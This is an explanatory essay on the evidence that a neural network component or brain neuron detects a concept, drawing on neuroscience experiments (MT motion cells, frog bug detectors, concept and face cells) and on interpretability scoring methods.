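# What evidence shows that a part of a neural network detects a concept

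## What the claim says and three kinds of evidence for it

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the details of that arithmetic but doesn't assign meanings to the numbers in between. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, try to work out those meanings afterwards. They report that one part of a network detects dogs, another Arabic script, and another deception. A developer who believes that part of a model detects deception may monitor it for warnings, or suppress it and expect the model to become more honest. Neuroscientists have long made claims of the same form about brain cells, and their experiments and disagreements about how to describe the results are a good guide to what such claims require.

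A component is any part of a network to which someone attributes a concept. The simplest is a neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function. Its output on a given input to the network is its activation. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations per input, which together mark a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron, and its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A sparse autoencoder feature is a direction found by a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large set, with only a few active on any one input. The feature's activation is the weight of its direction in that sum.

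### Information, use and error

"The component detects dogs" can mean that its activation carries information about dogs, so that knowing the activation helps someone guess whether the picture contains one. This is a weak claim. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though the tree does not use it. The paper concludes that mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, can be high between a system's state and something in the world even when the state does not stand for that thing anywhere in the system's own processing.

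A stronger reading adds that the rest of the network uses the information. Parts of a brain can carry information that a particular kind of perception does not use. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of experiments that stimulate the visual cortex, describes cells that respond consistently to certain mismatched images in the two eyes, although the viewer sees no coherent depth in them. Depth perception apparently does not use the information these cells carry about the mismatch.

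On the strongest reading of the claim, the component can also be wrong. Suppose a "dog" neuron fires at a wolf. If the neuron's job is to indicate dogs, the firing is a mistake, whereas if the neuron merely carries information about dogs, the firing only weakens a correlation. But one could equally say that the neuron correctly indicates "dog or wolf", and the activations alone can't show which description is right.

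The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turned these three ideas into criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The setting is a system that performs a task on a set of inputs. The system's earlier layers turn each input into a vector of activations, and its later layers turn that vector into an output. Harding's criteria are:

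- Information: the activations, taken across the task's inputs, bear information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations on some input to misrepresent the property.

Harding uses a probe for the information criterion. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict the property from the activations and then tests on new inputs. If Z is the property and h is the activations, their mutual information is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The probe's expected loss (its cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong guesses) is at least H(Z|h), so the mutual information is at least H(Z) minus that loss. For example, if half the pictures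 contain dogs, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a picture contains a dog.

To test whether a network uses information about a property, the experimenter intervenes on the activations so that they carry less of that information, leaves them otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. Reducing the information is hard because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read it, so Harding requires that the change make every plausible successful probe less certain. It is also hard to leave the rest unchanged, because the same activations carry other information. For example, to choose between "wave" and "waves" after "the man with the children", a language model may use both the number of each noun and the grammar of the sentence. An intervention that scrambled both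 would not show which of them the model had used.

Harding includes misrepresentation because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's invented examples, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something inside BERT can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

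Philosophers disagree about this criterion. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises the problem that a language model, by its own standards, predicts the next word well, so any standard by which its inner state is wrong seems to come from an interpreter. Harding addresses this by stipulating the task. A state is then incorrect if it leads the later layers to treat the input as having a property that it lacks, and the task determines which outputs are good or bad. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and objects that tying representation to a task makes the resulting claims less general. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. Anyone who wants to use a component as an alarm still has to count its errors, because the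 alarm's value depends on its false positives and misses. That count measures how well the component fits the label the researcher chose, but doesn't establish whether the network itself has made a mistake.

### Selectivity, necessity and sufficiency

Experiments provide three kinds of evidence about these readings. The first is selectivity, the degree to which a component responds to a concept and not to other things. Researchers measure it by recording activations without changing the network. Selectivity is evidence that a component carries information about the concept. However, a layer may carry plenty of information about dogs that a probe can read, even if no single neuron in the layer is selective for dogs.

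Testing whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour requires intervening on it. Under stated conditions, a component is necessary if removing it eliminates or impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. Researchers usually remove a component by ablation, which replaces its activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input. They activate a component by adding to its activation or fixing that activation at a chosen value (steering), or by copying its activation from one input into the network's run on another (activation patching). Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to evaluating such work, compares ablation to lesions in neuroscience, and steering and patching to electrical stimulation.

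The words "necessary" and "sufficient" come from logic, where they mean something stricter. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, "if I opened the door, I used the key" makes using the key a necessary condition of opening the door, and opening the door a sufficient condition of having used the key. So in logic, whenever A is sufficient for B, B is necessary for A, and a single exception refutes both claims. In the laboratory, two different experiments on the same component and behaviour test for necessity and sufficiency. Neither result implies the other, and both usually rest on averages over many trials.

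Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argued that this borrowing of "necessary and sufficient" had led biologists, especially neuroscientists, into errors such as wrongly dismissing neurons that matter. They proposed saying "indispensable and inducing" instead or, better still, stating in full what each experiment can show. An editorial in Nature (2018) estimated that about 3,500 papers a year use "necessary and sufficient". Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists have used the phrase for about 70 years as shorthand for what happens when they remove a gene's function or add to it. They wrote that the phrase summarises manipulations and was never meant to define the gene.

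Both sides accept that the results hold only under certain conditions, which matters more than their dispute over vocabulary. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, gives the example of a brainstem structure said to be sufficient for a mouse's cries. The mouse also needs vocal cords and lungs to cry, and the cry may also depend on the chemical state of circuits further along, which the experimenter has not measured. Gomez-Marin goes further in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (2017). He argues that calling a circuit sufficient for a behaviour really means that activating it was enough for the experimenter to reproduce the behaviour in that setting. This leaves open how the animal produces the behaviour when nobody interferes. The problem is just as serious in a neural network,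 where an experimenter can set any activation to a value that no ordinary input would cause.

### Five units in toy networks

The very small networks below show how one of the three kinds of evidence can be present without another. Each network receives a picture and should output "dog" if the picture contains a dog. Every unit is either on or off. A unit is necessary if switching it off when the picture shows a dog makes the output "dog" disappear. It is sufficient if switching it on when the picture shows a cat changes the output to "dog".

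| Unit | On for | Output is "dog" when | Selective | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which has a backup | dogs | A or its backup, also on for dogs, is on | yes | no | yes |
| B, which nothing reads | dogs | a different dog unit is on | yes | no | no |
| C, which is always on | every picture | C and a dog unit are both on | no | yes | no |
| D, which needs a partner | dogs | D and its partner, also on for dogs, are both on | yes | yes | no |
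| E, which is normally silent | no picture | E or a dog unit is on | no | no | yes |

Units A, B and D have the same activations on every picture, so they cannot be distinguished by recording. They differ only in how the output uses them. Intervening cannot distinguish A from E, or C from D. Switching A on and off gives the same results as switching E on and off, yet E has never responded to a dog. Anderson and Sternberg have a comparison that fits C. A car will not move without petrol, but a full tank makes it go no faster than half a tank. Pressing the accelerator harder, by contrast, changes the speed.

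Unit A is hard to classify with any simple rule. Kotchoubey, Tretter and colleagues (2016), in *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience*, suggest that assigning a mental function to a brain structure requires showing that the structure is both necessary and sufficient for it. That rule would reject A, which responds to dogs and drives the output, because the network has a backup that makes A unnecessary. Real brains may contain similar cases. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, researchers could easily have overlooked that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, is sufficient for retrieving a memory, because a number of studies had argued that it is not necessary. Harding's test for use is also a removal test, and A alone would fail it. The test works better on the whole vector of activations that the later layers receive, because that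 vector includes both A and its backup.

### Motion perception in monkeys

All three kinds of evidence agreed in a set of experiments on the middle temporal area, or MT, a small region of the visual cortex. MT was a promising place to look because most of its cells are direction-selective, meaning that they fire more for motion in one direction than in others. The review *Auditory and Visual Motion Processing and Integration in the Primate Cerebral Cortex* reports that roughly 85% of MT cells are direction-selective, compared with about 15% in the primary visual cortex. MT cells with the same preferred direction also sit together in columns, so an electrode can excite many of them at once.

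Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe the experiments together in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*. They trained five rhesus monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. The monkey kept its eyes on a central point while dots flickered in a round window off to one side for a second or two. Each dot was soon replaced by another. A certain percentage of the new dots appeared at the same distance and direction from the old ones, so they seemed to drift together, and the rest appeared at random. The monkey then looked towards one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions it had seen, and got a drink if it was right. Its threshold was the percentage of drifting dots at which it chose correctly 82% of the time.

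For the recordings, the experimenters placed the window over the part of the visual field that a neuron responded to and moved the dots in the neuron's preferred direction or the opposite one. To compare the neuron's performance with the monkey's on the same trials, they imagined an observer who sees only the spike counts of this neuron and of a twin with the opposite preference, and always chooses the direction preferred by whichever fired more. The observer's chance of being right is the probability that a count from a preferred-direction trial exceeds a count from an opposite-direction trial. One neuron reached threshold at 4.4% drifting dots, while the monkey needed 6.1%. Of 60 neurons in two monkeys, 76% had thresholds within a factor of two of the animal's. Newsome and colleagues call the information in these neurons sufficient to account for the monkeys' performance. "Sufficient" here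 describes the quality of the signal, not the effect of activating the neurons, so the recordings leave open the possibility that every one of them is a unit B.

The lesions, which Newsome and Paré first reported in 1988, addressed that possibility. An injection of ibotenic acid, a nerve poison, destroyed two to three square millimetres of cortex at the place in MT that corresponded to the window. The next day the monkey's threshold was three to eight times as high as before. Its threshold on the other side of the visual field, which the opposite hemisphere handles, had not changed, so the monkey had not lost interest or thirst. In the affected part of the field, it could still tell the orientation of a faint stationary grating as well as before, so general damage to its sight is an unlikely explanation. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

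With daily practice, the first monkey was back to normal within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, also improved but kept a permanent deficit. Newsome and colleagues infer that pathways outside MT partly compensated for the loss. (*The Neuroscience Lens* treats the deficits from lesions as permanent, but the first monkey's was not.) "Necessary" here therefore means necessary for the best performance shortly after the damage. Newsome and colleagues also raise a doubt that the recovery does not resolve. MT might supply only a steady, unspecific drive to another area that carries the actual direction signals, and losing MT would then cause the same deficit. Unit C plays this role in the toy networks.

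Stimulating the cells could distinguish the two possibilities, since adding unspecific drive should not favour one direction over the other. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) first published these experiments, in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*. On a random half of the trials, they passed a current of 10 microamperes through an electrode in MT for as long as the dots were visible, at a site where neighbouring cells shared a preferred direction. They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of those it biased them towards the direction that the stimulated cells preferred. In one experiment the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots drift in that direction, and in another experiment the equivalent was 20.1%. At two sites a quarter of a millimetre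 apart, with opposite preferred directions, the current biased the same monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect shrank or vanished when the electrode was in a part of MT that responded to a different region of the visual field from the one containing the dots.

Parker and Newsome later required this kind of result in their 1998 criteria for linking neurons to perception. Cicmil and Krug count seven criteria, one of which is that directly interfering with the firing of the candidate neurons should measurably change what the viewer reports. The MT stimulation met this criterion with unusual precision, because the experimenters could predict the direction of the change at each site from a recording made beforehand.

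The agreement has limits. At 32 of the 62 sites the current had no significant effect. The lesion covered a far larger area than the current, which the experimenters estimated directly excited cells within about 0.085 millimetres of the electrode tip. Anderson and Sternberg warn that when experimenters manipulate populations, different cells may be responsible for the loss and for the gain, so the conclusion applies to groups of MT cells, not to individual cells. Cicmil and Krug report that when the current was raised to 80 microamperes, the bias disappeared and the monkeys simply performed worse. The experimenters always applied the current while the monkey was watching a moving display, so they showed only that it was sufficient to shift a judgement the monkey was already making.

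Newsome and colleagues claim only that judgements in this task depend in part on direction-selective cells in MT. They had designed the display to excite those cells as strongly as possible and to give other mechanisms little useful information. A later experiment by Uka and DeAngelis, which Cicmil and Krug describe, shows why the claim needs to be limited to a particular task. Many MT cells also respond to depth. Stimulating them biased monkeys' judgements of coarse differences in depth but not of fine ones, even though some of the cells were sensitive enough to account for the animals' performance on the fine task.

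## What selective responses showed in the brain

Several of the best-known claims about what a brain cell detects rest on recordings alone, without the lesion and electrical stimulation experiments that supported the claim about MT. The recordings made it plausible that a single cell could respond to something as specific as an insect or an actress, but they did not show which property of the insect or actress it responded to, or what else would have excited it.

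### The frog's bug detector

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve, each of which carries the output of one retinal cell. Earlier researchers had tested such fibres with small spots of light and sorted them by whether they fired when the spot went on, off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that such findings could be true but misleading, because a spot of light has few of the properties that matter to a hungry frog. They placed a grey aluminium hemisphere around the frog's eye and used magnets to move objects across its inner surface to test responses to edges, corners, patterns and fly-sized objects.

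One group of fibres, which the researchers named net convexity detectors, fired when a small dark object moved into the fibre's field, the part of the scene it covered, and kept firing if the object stopped there. A straight edge had no effect. A dark square slightly wider than the field made the fibre fire well if it entered corner first, but not if it entered edge first. Objects lighter than the background produced almost no response. The fibre did not fire when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. They wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

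A plain black disc on a magnet also excited the fibres, so they can fire without a bug. In a pond, however, nearly everything small, dark and rounded that moves against its background is a bug. When two properties almost always appear together in the inputs, recordings made on those inputs cannot show which one a cell detects. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pond scenes contain a small dark moving object, and 98 of these objects are bugs and two are drifting seeds. A fibre that fires at all 100 fits the description "small dark moving object" perfectly and "bug" almost perfectly. Because a cell's firing varies from one trial to the next, a difference of two scenes is too small to decide between the descriptions. In a laboratory where every moving object is a disc, the fibre fires with no bug present, which rules out the description "bug".

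The frog's behaviour does not settle the matter either. Lettvin and colleagues note that a frog will leap at a dangled piece of meat or any other small moving object, but will starve surrounded by food that does not move. As with the "dog" neuron that fires at a wolf, one could either call the response to the disc a mistake or change the label to "small dark moving object".

Lettvin and colleagues named each group of fibres after the quality that excited it most. They considered measuring how the firing varied with every property of a moving pattern, but judged this hardly possible. To study curvature alone, they would have had to try all arrangements of three spots, moving in many different ways. Each label therefore depends on which comparisons the experimenters thought to make. The comparison using the photograph was a good one because it separated movement against the background from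 movement in general, while a disc moving on a blank screen has both. Even so, the groups were not sharply defined, and some convexity detectors responded well to very slightly curved edges.

### Cells that respond to one person

A written name shares no visual features with a face, so it is a good way to separate a person from the person's looks. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used names this way in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, a study of eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In a screening session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures excited at least one unit (one neuron, or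 a few whose signals the electrode could not separate). In a later session, usually the same day, they showed the patient three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures.

One unit in the hippocampus fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all at the other 80 pictures, some of which showed her with the actor Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, the words "Halle Berry" and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not at Catwoman when someone else wore the costume. In a third recording, the patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and the unit fired at both buildings and at the words "Sydney Opera", but not at "Eiffel Tower". Its firing matched what the patient believed, but the buildings looked alike enough to confuse the patient, so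 their appearance might also explain why the unit fired at both.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues scored each unit by the probability that a picture of the person would produce a stronger response than one of the other pictures, much as Newsome and colleagues had scored cells in MT. They repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures, and accepted a unit only if its score for the person was higher than all 99 of those scores. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 passed this test, with a median score of 0.94. Only eight of the 132 responded both to an individual and to the individual's written name. The evidence that a unit responds to the person, rather than to a visual feature the pictures share, is therefore much stronger for the Halle Berry unit than for most of the others.

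A unit can have a high score and still fire at other times. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a hippocampal neuron with a very selective response to a picture of Stonehenge. During the session, it fired 45% of its spikes in response to that picture and the other 55% in response to 11 other pictures or between trials.

The press made these cells famous as the "Halle Berry neuron" and the "Jennifer Aniston cell". *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts that science writers soon asked whether they were grandmother cells, hypothetical neurons that each stand for a single person or thing. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already argued against that interpretation. Eight of their 51 units responded to two different people or things. They also reasoned that half an hour with a patient is enough to test only a tiny fraction of what the patient could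 recognise, so if each cell responded to only one thing, they would have been very unlikely to find it.

### How many untested items would excite the same cell

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) turned this last point into a calculation in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. In a simplified version, suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 things, the experimenter shows 100 of them, and a cell responds to exactly one. If the cell responds to only one of the 10,000, there is a 1% chance that that thing was among the 100 shown. If the cell responds to 100 of the 10,000, there is about a 37% chance that exactly one of them was shown. The observation is therefore about 37 times as likely if the cell responds to 100 things as if it responds to only one.

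That comparison alone would not be a fair test of the grandmother cell idea, because someone who records from many cells and reports only those that respond will sometimes find one by luck. A fair test has to count all the cells, including those that never respond. In the data that Waydo and colleagues analysed, the average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If every unit responded to one thing in 10,000, each session would have an average of 42 × 88 / 10,000, or about 0.37, responsive units, which is roughly one in every three sessions. The actual average was 7.9 responsive units per session.

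Waydo and colleagues worked with the sparseness *a*, the fraction of all recognisable things to which a cell responds. The probability that a cell responds to exactly *s* of *S* pictures is then

C(*S*, *s*) × *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*),

where C(*S*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures out of *S*. They started by treating every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely and used Bayes' rule to find which values the responses favoured. They extended the method to whole sessions, so that unresponsive cells counted too, and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. The average estimate was 0.54% if a response had to exceed the cell's baseline by five standard deviations, and 1.2% if three were enough.

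A typical adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects. At a sparseness of 0.54%, each cell would respond to between 50 and 150 of them, and a typical picture would excite about five million neurons in the medial temporal lobe. But such a cell would look far more selective in the experiment. It would have a 38% chance of responding to any of 88 pictures, and those that responded would respond to only 1.3 pictures on average, so a test of this size makes it hard to distinguish a cell that responds to a hundred objects from one that responds to a single object.

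The range of 50 to 150 is much less certain than the conclusion that the cells respond to more than one thing. The calculation assumes that every unit has the same sparseness and that the responses to different pictures are independent, but they would not be independent if several of the pictures showed the same person. A sparseness of 0.54% would predict about 16 responsive units per session, twice as many as the researchers found. Some units may also have had nothing to do with recognising objects, and when Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive ones, the estimated sparseness rose to 0.9%.

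Other biases work in the opposite direction. Electrodes miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session, and the pictures showed people and places that the patients knew, which may excite more cells than unfamiliar ones do. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. They also consider that the cells may signal how recent or familiar something is, rather than what it is. The relevant total might then be the few hundred things that the patient is currently keeping track of in memory, and each cell might respond to only one or a few of those. Either way, we need an estimate of how many things the test left out before we can conclude that a cell that responded to only one of the 88 pictures responds to only one thing.

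### What makes a cell a face cell

A cell can also help to identify a person without responding to that person alone. Cao et al. (2025) contrast two models of how the brain represents individual faces. In the exemplar-based model, highly selective cells each respond to many different pictures of a particular person, as the Aniston unit did. In the feature-based model, each cell's activity varies with facial features, and many such cells together identify the face. The inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a large region for recognising objects, contains small areas called face patches, where many cells respond more to faces than to other things. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether these cells use a code specific to faces or respond to visual features that faces happen to have.

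Cells called "face cells" vary widely in how selective they are. Duyck, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, required the response to faces to be at least twice the average response to bodies and fruits, and 173 of their 234 cells qualified. That rule alone would not exclude a cell that responded just as strongly to clocks. Other researchers use *d*′, the difference between the average responses to faces and to other objects, divided by the typical spread of the responses. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, required a *d*′ above 1. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, used a threshold of 0.2. If responses follow a bell curve, a random face produces a stronger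 response than a random object 76% of the time at a *d*′ of 1, but only 56% of the time at 0.2. For the units that Quian Quiroga and colleagues accepted, the median of the corresponding percentage was 94%.

Faces in natural scenes also usually appear above bodies. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports recordings from two macaques viewing such scenes. Their face cells responded to faces, but also to places where a body implied that a face should be, even when something else was there. Earlier experimenters had mostly shown faces and bodies separately and found that face cells ignored bodies. Both results can be right, because showing a body on its own is a different test from showing a body below a spot with no face.

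Sharma and colleagues tested whether face cells in macaques respond to whole faces or to their parts. They showed eight macaques 100 pictures of illusory faces, such as objects whose knobs or holes look like two eyes and a mouth, and 100 pictures of the same kinds of object without the illusion. Face cells responded more to the illusory faces, and still did when the researchers cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them, although people no longer easily saw a face. The preference came mainly from the quarters with the parts that served as eyes. Across 200 illusory faces, people's ratings of how easily they saw a face explained at most about 2% of the variation in a face cell's responses, on average. For these pictures, it is more accurate to say that the cells respond to certain round or eye-like parts than to what looks like a face.

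### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

Vinken and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that the code is general, because a cell's responses to objects other than faces predict how strongly it prefers faces. In the model behind this view, a cell's response is a weighted sum of an image's visual features, *r* = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + …, where each *f* is the amount of a feature and each *c* is the cell's weight for it. A cell with a large weight for roundness would respond more to an orange than to a fork, and strongly to a face, without any special treatment of faces. Defenders of a face-specific code think that the brain first detects a face and only then analyses its details. They can point out that people recognise a nose or a mouth best within a whole upright face, and that electrical stimulation of face patches distorts the subject's perception of faces but not of other objects.

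The two views lead to different predictions about the weights. If the code is general, estimating a cell's weights from objects alone should give the same result as estimating them from faces alone. Shi and colleagues tested this with 1,525 photographs of faces and 1,392 of other objects. Three macaques kept their eyes on a small spot while each picture appeared for 150 milliseconds, and probes recorded from hundreds of cells in two face patches. The researchers took the features from AlexNet, a neural network trained to classify photographs, and condensed its activations to 60 numbers per picture. They then estimated each cell's weights twice, once from its responses to objects and once from its responses to faces.

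They first averaged each response over the period from 50 to 220 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Across 151 cells, the weights from faces and the weights from objects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16 on the most important of the 60 dimensions and −0.07 on the next. The weights from faces explained none of the variation in the responses to objects, and the weights from objects explained none of the variation in the responses to faces. On this evidence alone, the general view would be wrong.

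Analysis in 20-millisecond windows showed that the weights for faces changed over time. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds, they resembled the weights for objects, as the general view predicts. At about 100 milliseconds, the weights for faces changed in less than 20 milliseconds, at about the same time across the cells, and their correlation with the weights for objects became negative. The weights for objects did not change. In 62% of the cells, the preference among faces clearly reversed on the two dimensions that best separate faces from objects. These cells fired most at first to the faces that differed most from objects on those dimensions, and later to the faces that differed least. Cells also became sensitive to new details. One, for example, began to distinguish faces by the distance between the eyes and the shape of the chin.

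Shi and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. One was that weights estimated from objects might fail on faces just because faces lie outside the range of the objects tested. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis on a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed effect should not appear. They used units of AlexNet, which by construction apply the same weights to every image, and found that the weights estimated from objects and from faces were correlated. The switch in the cells also did not depend on how strongly they were firing. The 100 most effective objects drove the cells 1.29 times as strongly as the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces triggered the change. The main results come from one session with one monkey, but recordings from the other two animals and from the second face patch showed much the same pattern.

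The neuroscientist Shahab Bakhtiari, who was not involved in the work, said in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that the two theories had described the same thing at different times. The choice of pictures mattered as much as the timing. An experimenter who showed only objects would have found one fixed code throughout, and one who showed only faces and stopped at 100 milliseconds would have had no reason to suspect a second. Averaging over the whole response hid the early agreement between the two sets of weights. Shi and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of face and object coding had not analysed changes over time.

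This also affects how to interpret the experiment with illusory faces. Sharma and colleagues averaged responses over the 150 milliseconds after the cells began to respond, which is long enough to include both codes. Shi and colleagues also tested illusory faces and found that they triggered the switch only weakly. The cells may therefore use the general code for illusory faces almost the whole time. If so, Sharma and colleagues described the responses to those pictures correctly, but their description does not apply to the later responses to real faces.

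The purpose of the switch is less clear. Shi and colleagues think the cells first help detect a face and then help tell one face from another. As evidence, they reconstructed the faces from the recorded activity and had a face-recognition network identify them. When they used enough cells, the network identified the faces more accurately from late responses than from early ones. Johannes Fahrenfort, another outside scientist, told The Transmitter that the switch could also reflect a change in how the brain organises the image, or in conscious experience. The monkeys only had to look at a spot, so their behaviour cannot show which interpretation is right.

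Decoding individual faces from the cells' responses doesn't show that the monkey uses those responses to tell faces apart. Rossion and Taubert (2017) made this objection in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* to an earlier study by Chang and Tsao, which had also decoded individual faces from face cells. They asked what result would have counted as failure, and whether a set of features built from round fruits would have worked as well. The comparisons with objects and with AlexNet units partly answer that criticism for the switch, but they don't show that the monkey uses the information. Rossion and Taubert cite a lesion experiment by Heywood and Cowey on the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the cortex where researchers typically record from face cells. Monkeys that had lost it on both sides were only slightly worse at recognising individual faces, but had severe difficulty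 judging where a face was looking.

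## Measuring how selectively a network component responds

Networks are much easier to record from than brains. A trained network gives the same activation every time it receives the same input, and a researcher can record every component on millions of inputs, whereas Waydo and colleagues had about 88 pictures per session. The harder task is to decide what to compare the activations with, and how to express the comparison as a number. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that researchers had used a wide variety of scores, often without justifying the choice. They fitted 19 earlier studies into a common framework, in which nearly every method follows the same steps:

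1. Choose a dataset of inputs. It should not include the inputs that suggested the label, because those will fit it anyway.
2. Mark where the concept occurs. The marks may come from an annotated dataset, paid raters or another model, or the researcher may generate new inputs that contain the concept. They may apply to whole pictures, to pixels or to tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads.
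3. Run the network and record the component's activation on each input.
4. Set a threshold above which the component counts as firing, often so that it fires on a fixed share of inputs such as the top 5%, or keep the full range of activations.
5. Compute a score from the list of activations and the list of marks.

### What each score leaves out

With a threshold in place, each input falls into one of four groups. It is a true positive (TP) if the concept is present and the component fires, a false positive (FP) if the component fires without the concept, a false negative (FN) if the concept is present and the component stays silent, and a true negative (TN) if both are absent. The common scores are:

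- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of firings that are on the concept. It leaves out misses, so a component that fires at one dog in a thousand and at nothing else has perfect precision.
- Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the component fires. It leaves out false alarms, so a component that is always on has perfect recall.
- F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU), TP / (TP + FP + FN), takes all inputs with the concept, a firing or both, and gives the share that have both. Since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), the two always rank components in the same order. Both leave out true negatives, and both depend on the threshold.
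- The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random input with the concept produces a higher activation than a random input without it, with ties counting half. Newsome and colleagues used the same calculation for cells in MT. It needs no threshold, but it uses only the order of the activations and takes no account of how common the concept is.
- Correlation, Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*cᵢ* − *c̄*) / (*n σₐ σ_c*), compares each activation *aᵢ* with the mark *cᵢ*, where *ā* and *c̄* are the averages over *n* inputs and the *σ*s are the standard deviations. It takes the size of activations into account, but a few very large ones can dominate it, and it does not show whether a low value comes from misses or false alarms.
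- Mutual information picks up any statistical relationship between activation and concept. It leaves out the direction, so a component that falls silent at dogs can score as high as one that fires at them.

None of these scores shows whether the component responds just as well to something else. To account for this, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, define a neuron's selectivity for a concept as its mutual information with that concept divided by the sum of its mutual information with every concept on their list. If a neuron's mutual information is 0.3 with dogs and 0.1 each with cats, wolves and foxes, its selectivity for dogs is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. If the researcher drops wolves and foxes from the list, its selectivity rises to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, although the neuron has not changed.

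Knauer and colleagues saw this in their own data when they studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. They used records from a hospital emergency department and treated the diagnostic codes as concepts, with 354 narrow codes, 282 intermediate ones and 24 broad ones. Neurons had higher selectivity scores for the broad codes, which the researchers attribute to the division. To find which scores exceeded chance, they shuffled the codes among the records many times and recomputed the scores. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were both significantly informative about a code and significantly selective for it.

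A high share can also arise by chance when a researcher searches through many neurons and concepts. Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) applied a related measure to an earlier version of TabPFN. One neuron had a selectivity of 0.53 for transport accidents, but after correction for the number of neuron-concept pairs, this was consistent with chance (*p* = 0.89). The highest selectivity they found was 0.73, and they concluded that none of the neurons they had found were grandmother cells.

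### When the concept is rare

Take a component that fires on 90% of inputs with the concept and on 2% of the others. In a balanced test with 1,000 inputs of each kind, it fires correctly 900 times and wrongly 20 times, so its precision is 900 / 920, or about 98%. Now suppose that the concept occurs in 1% of 10,000 inputs. The component fires on 90 of the 100 inputs with the concept and on 198 of the 9,900 without it. Its precision is 90 / 288, or about 31%, so more than two in three firings are false alarms. In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of inputs that contain the concept), *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of other inputs on which the component fires, then

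precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The table shows the other scores for the same component, which is treated as either on or off. Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the component is on and the concept is present, or the component is off and the concept is absent.

| Score | Concept in 50% of inputs | Concept in 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 31% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
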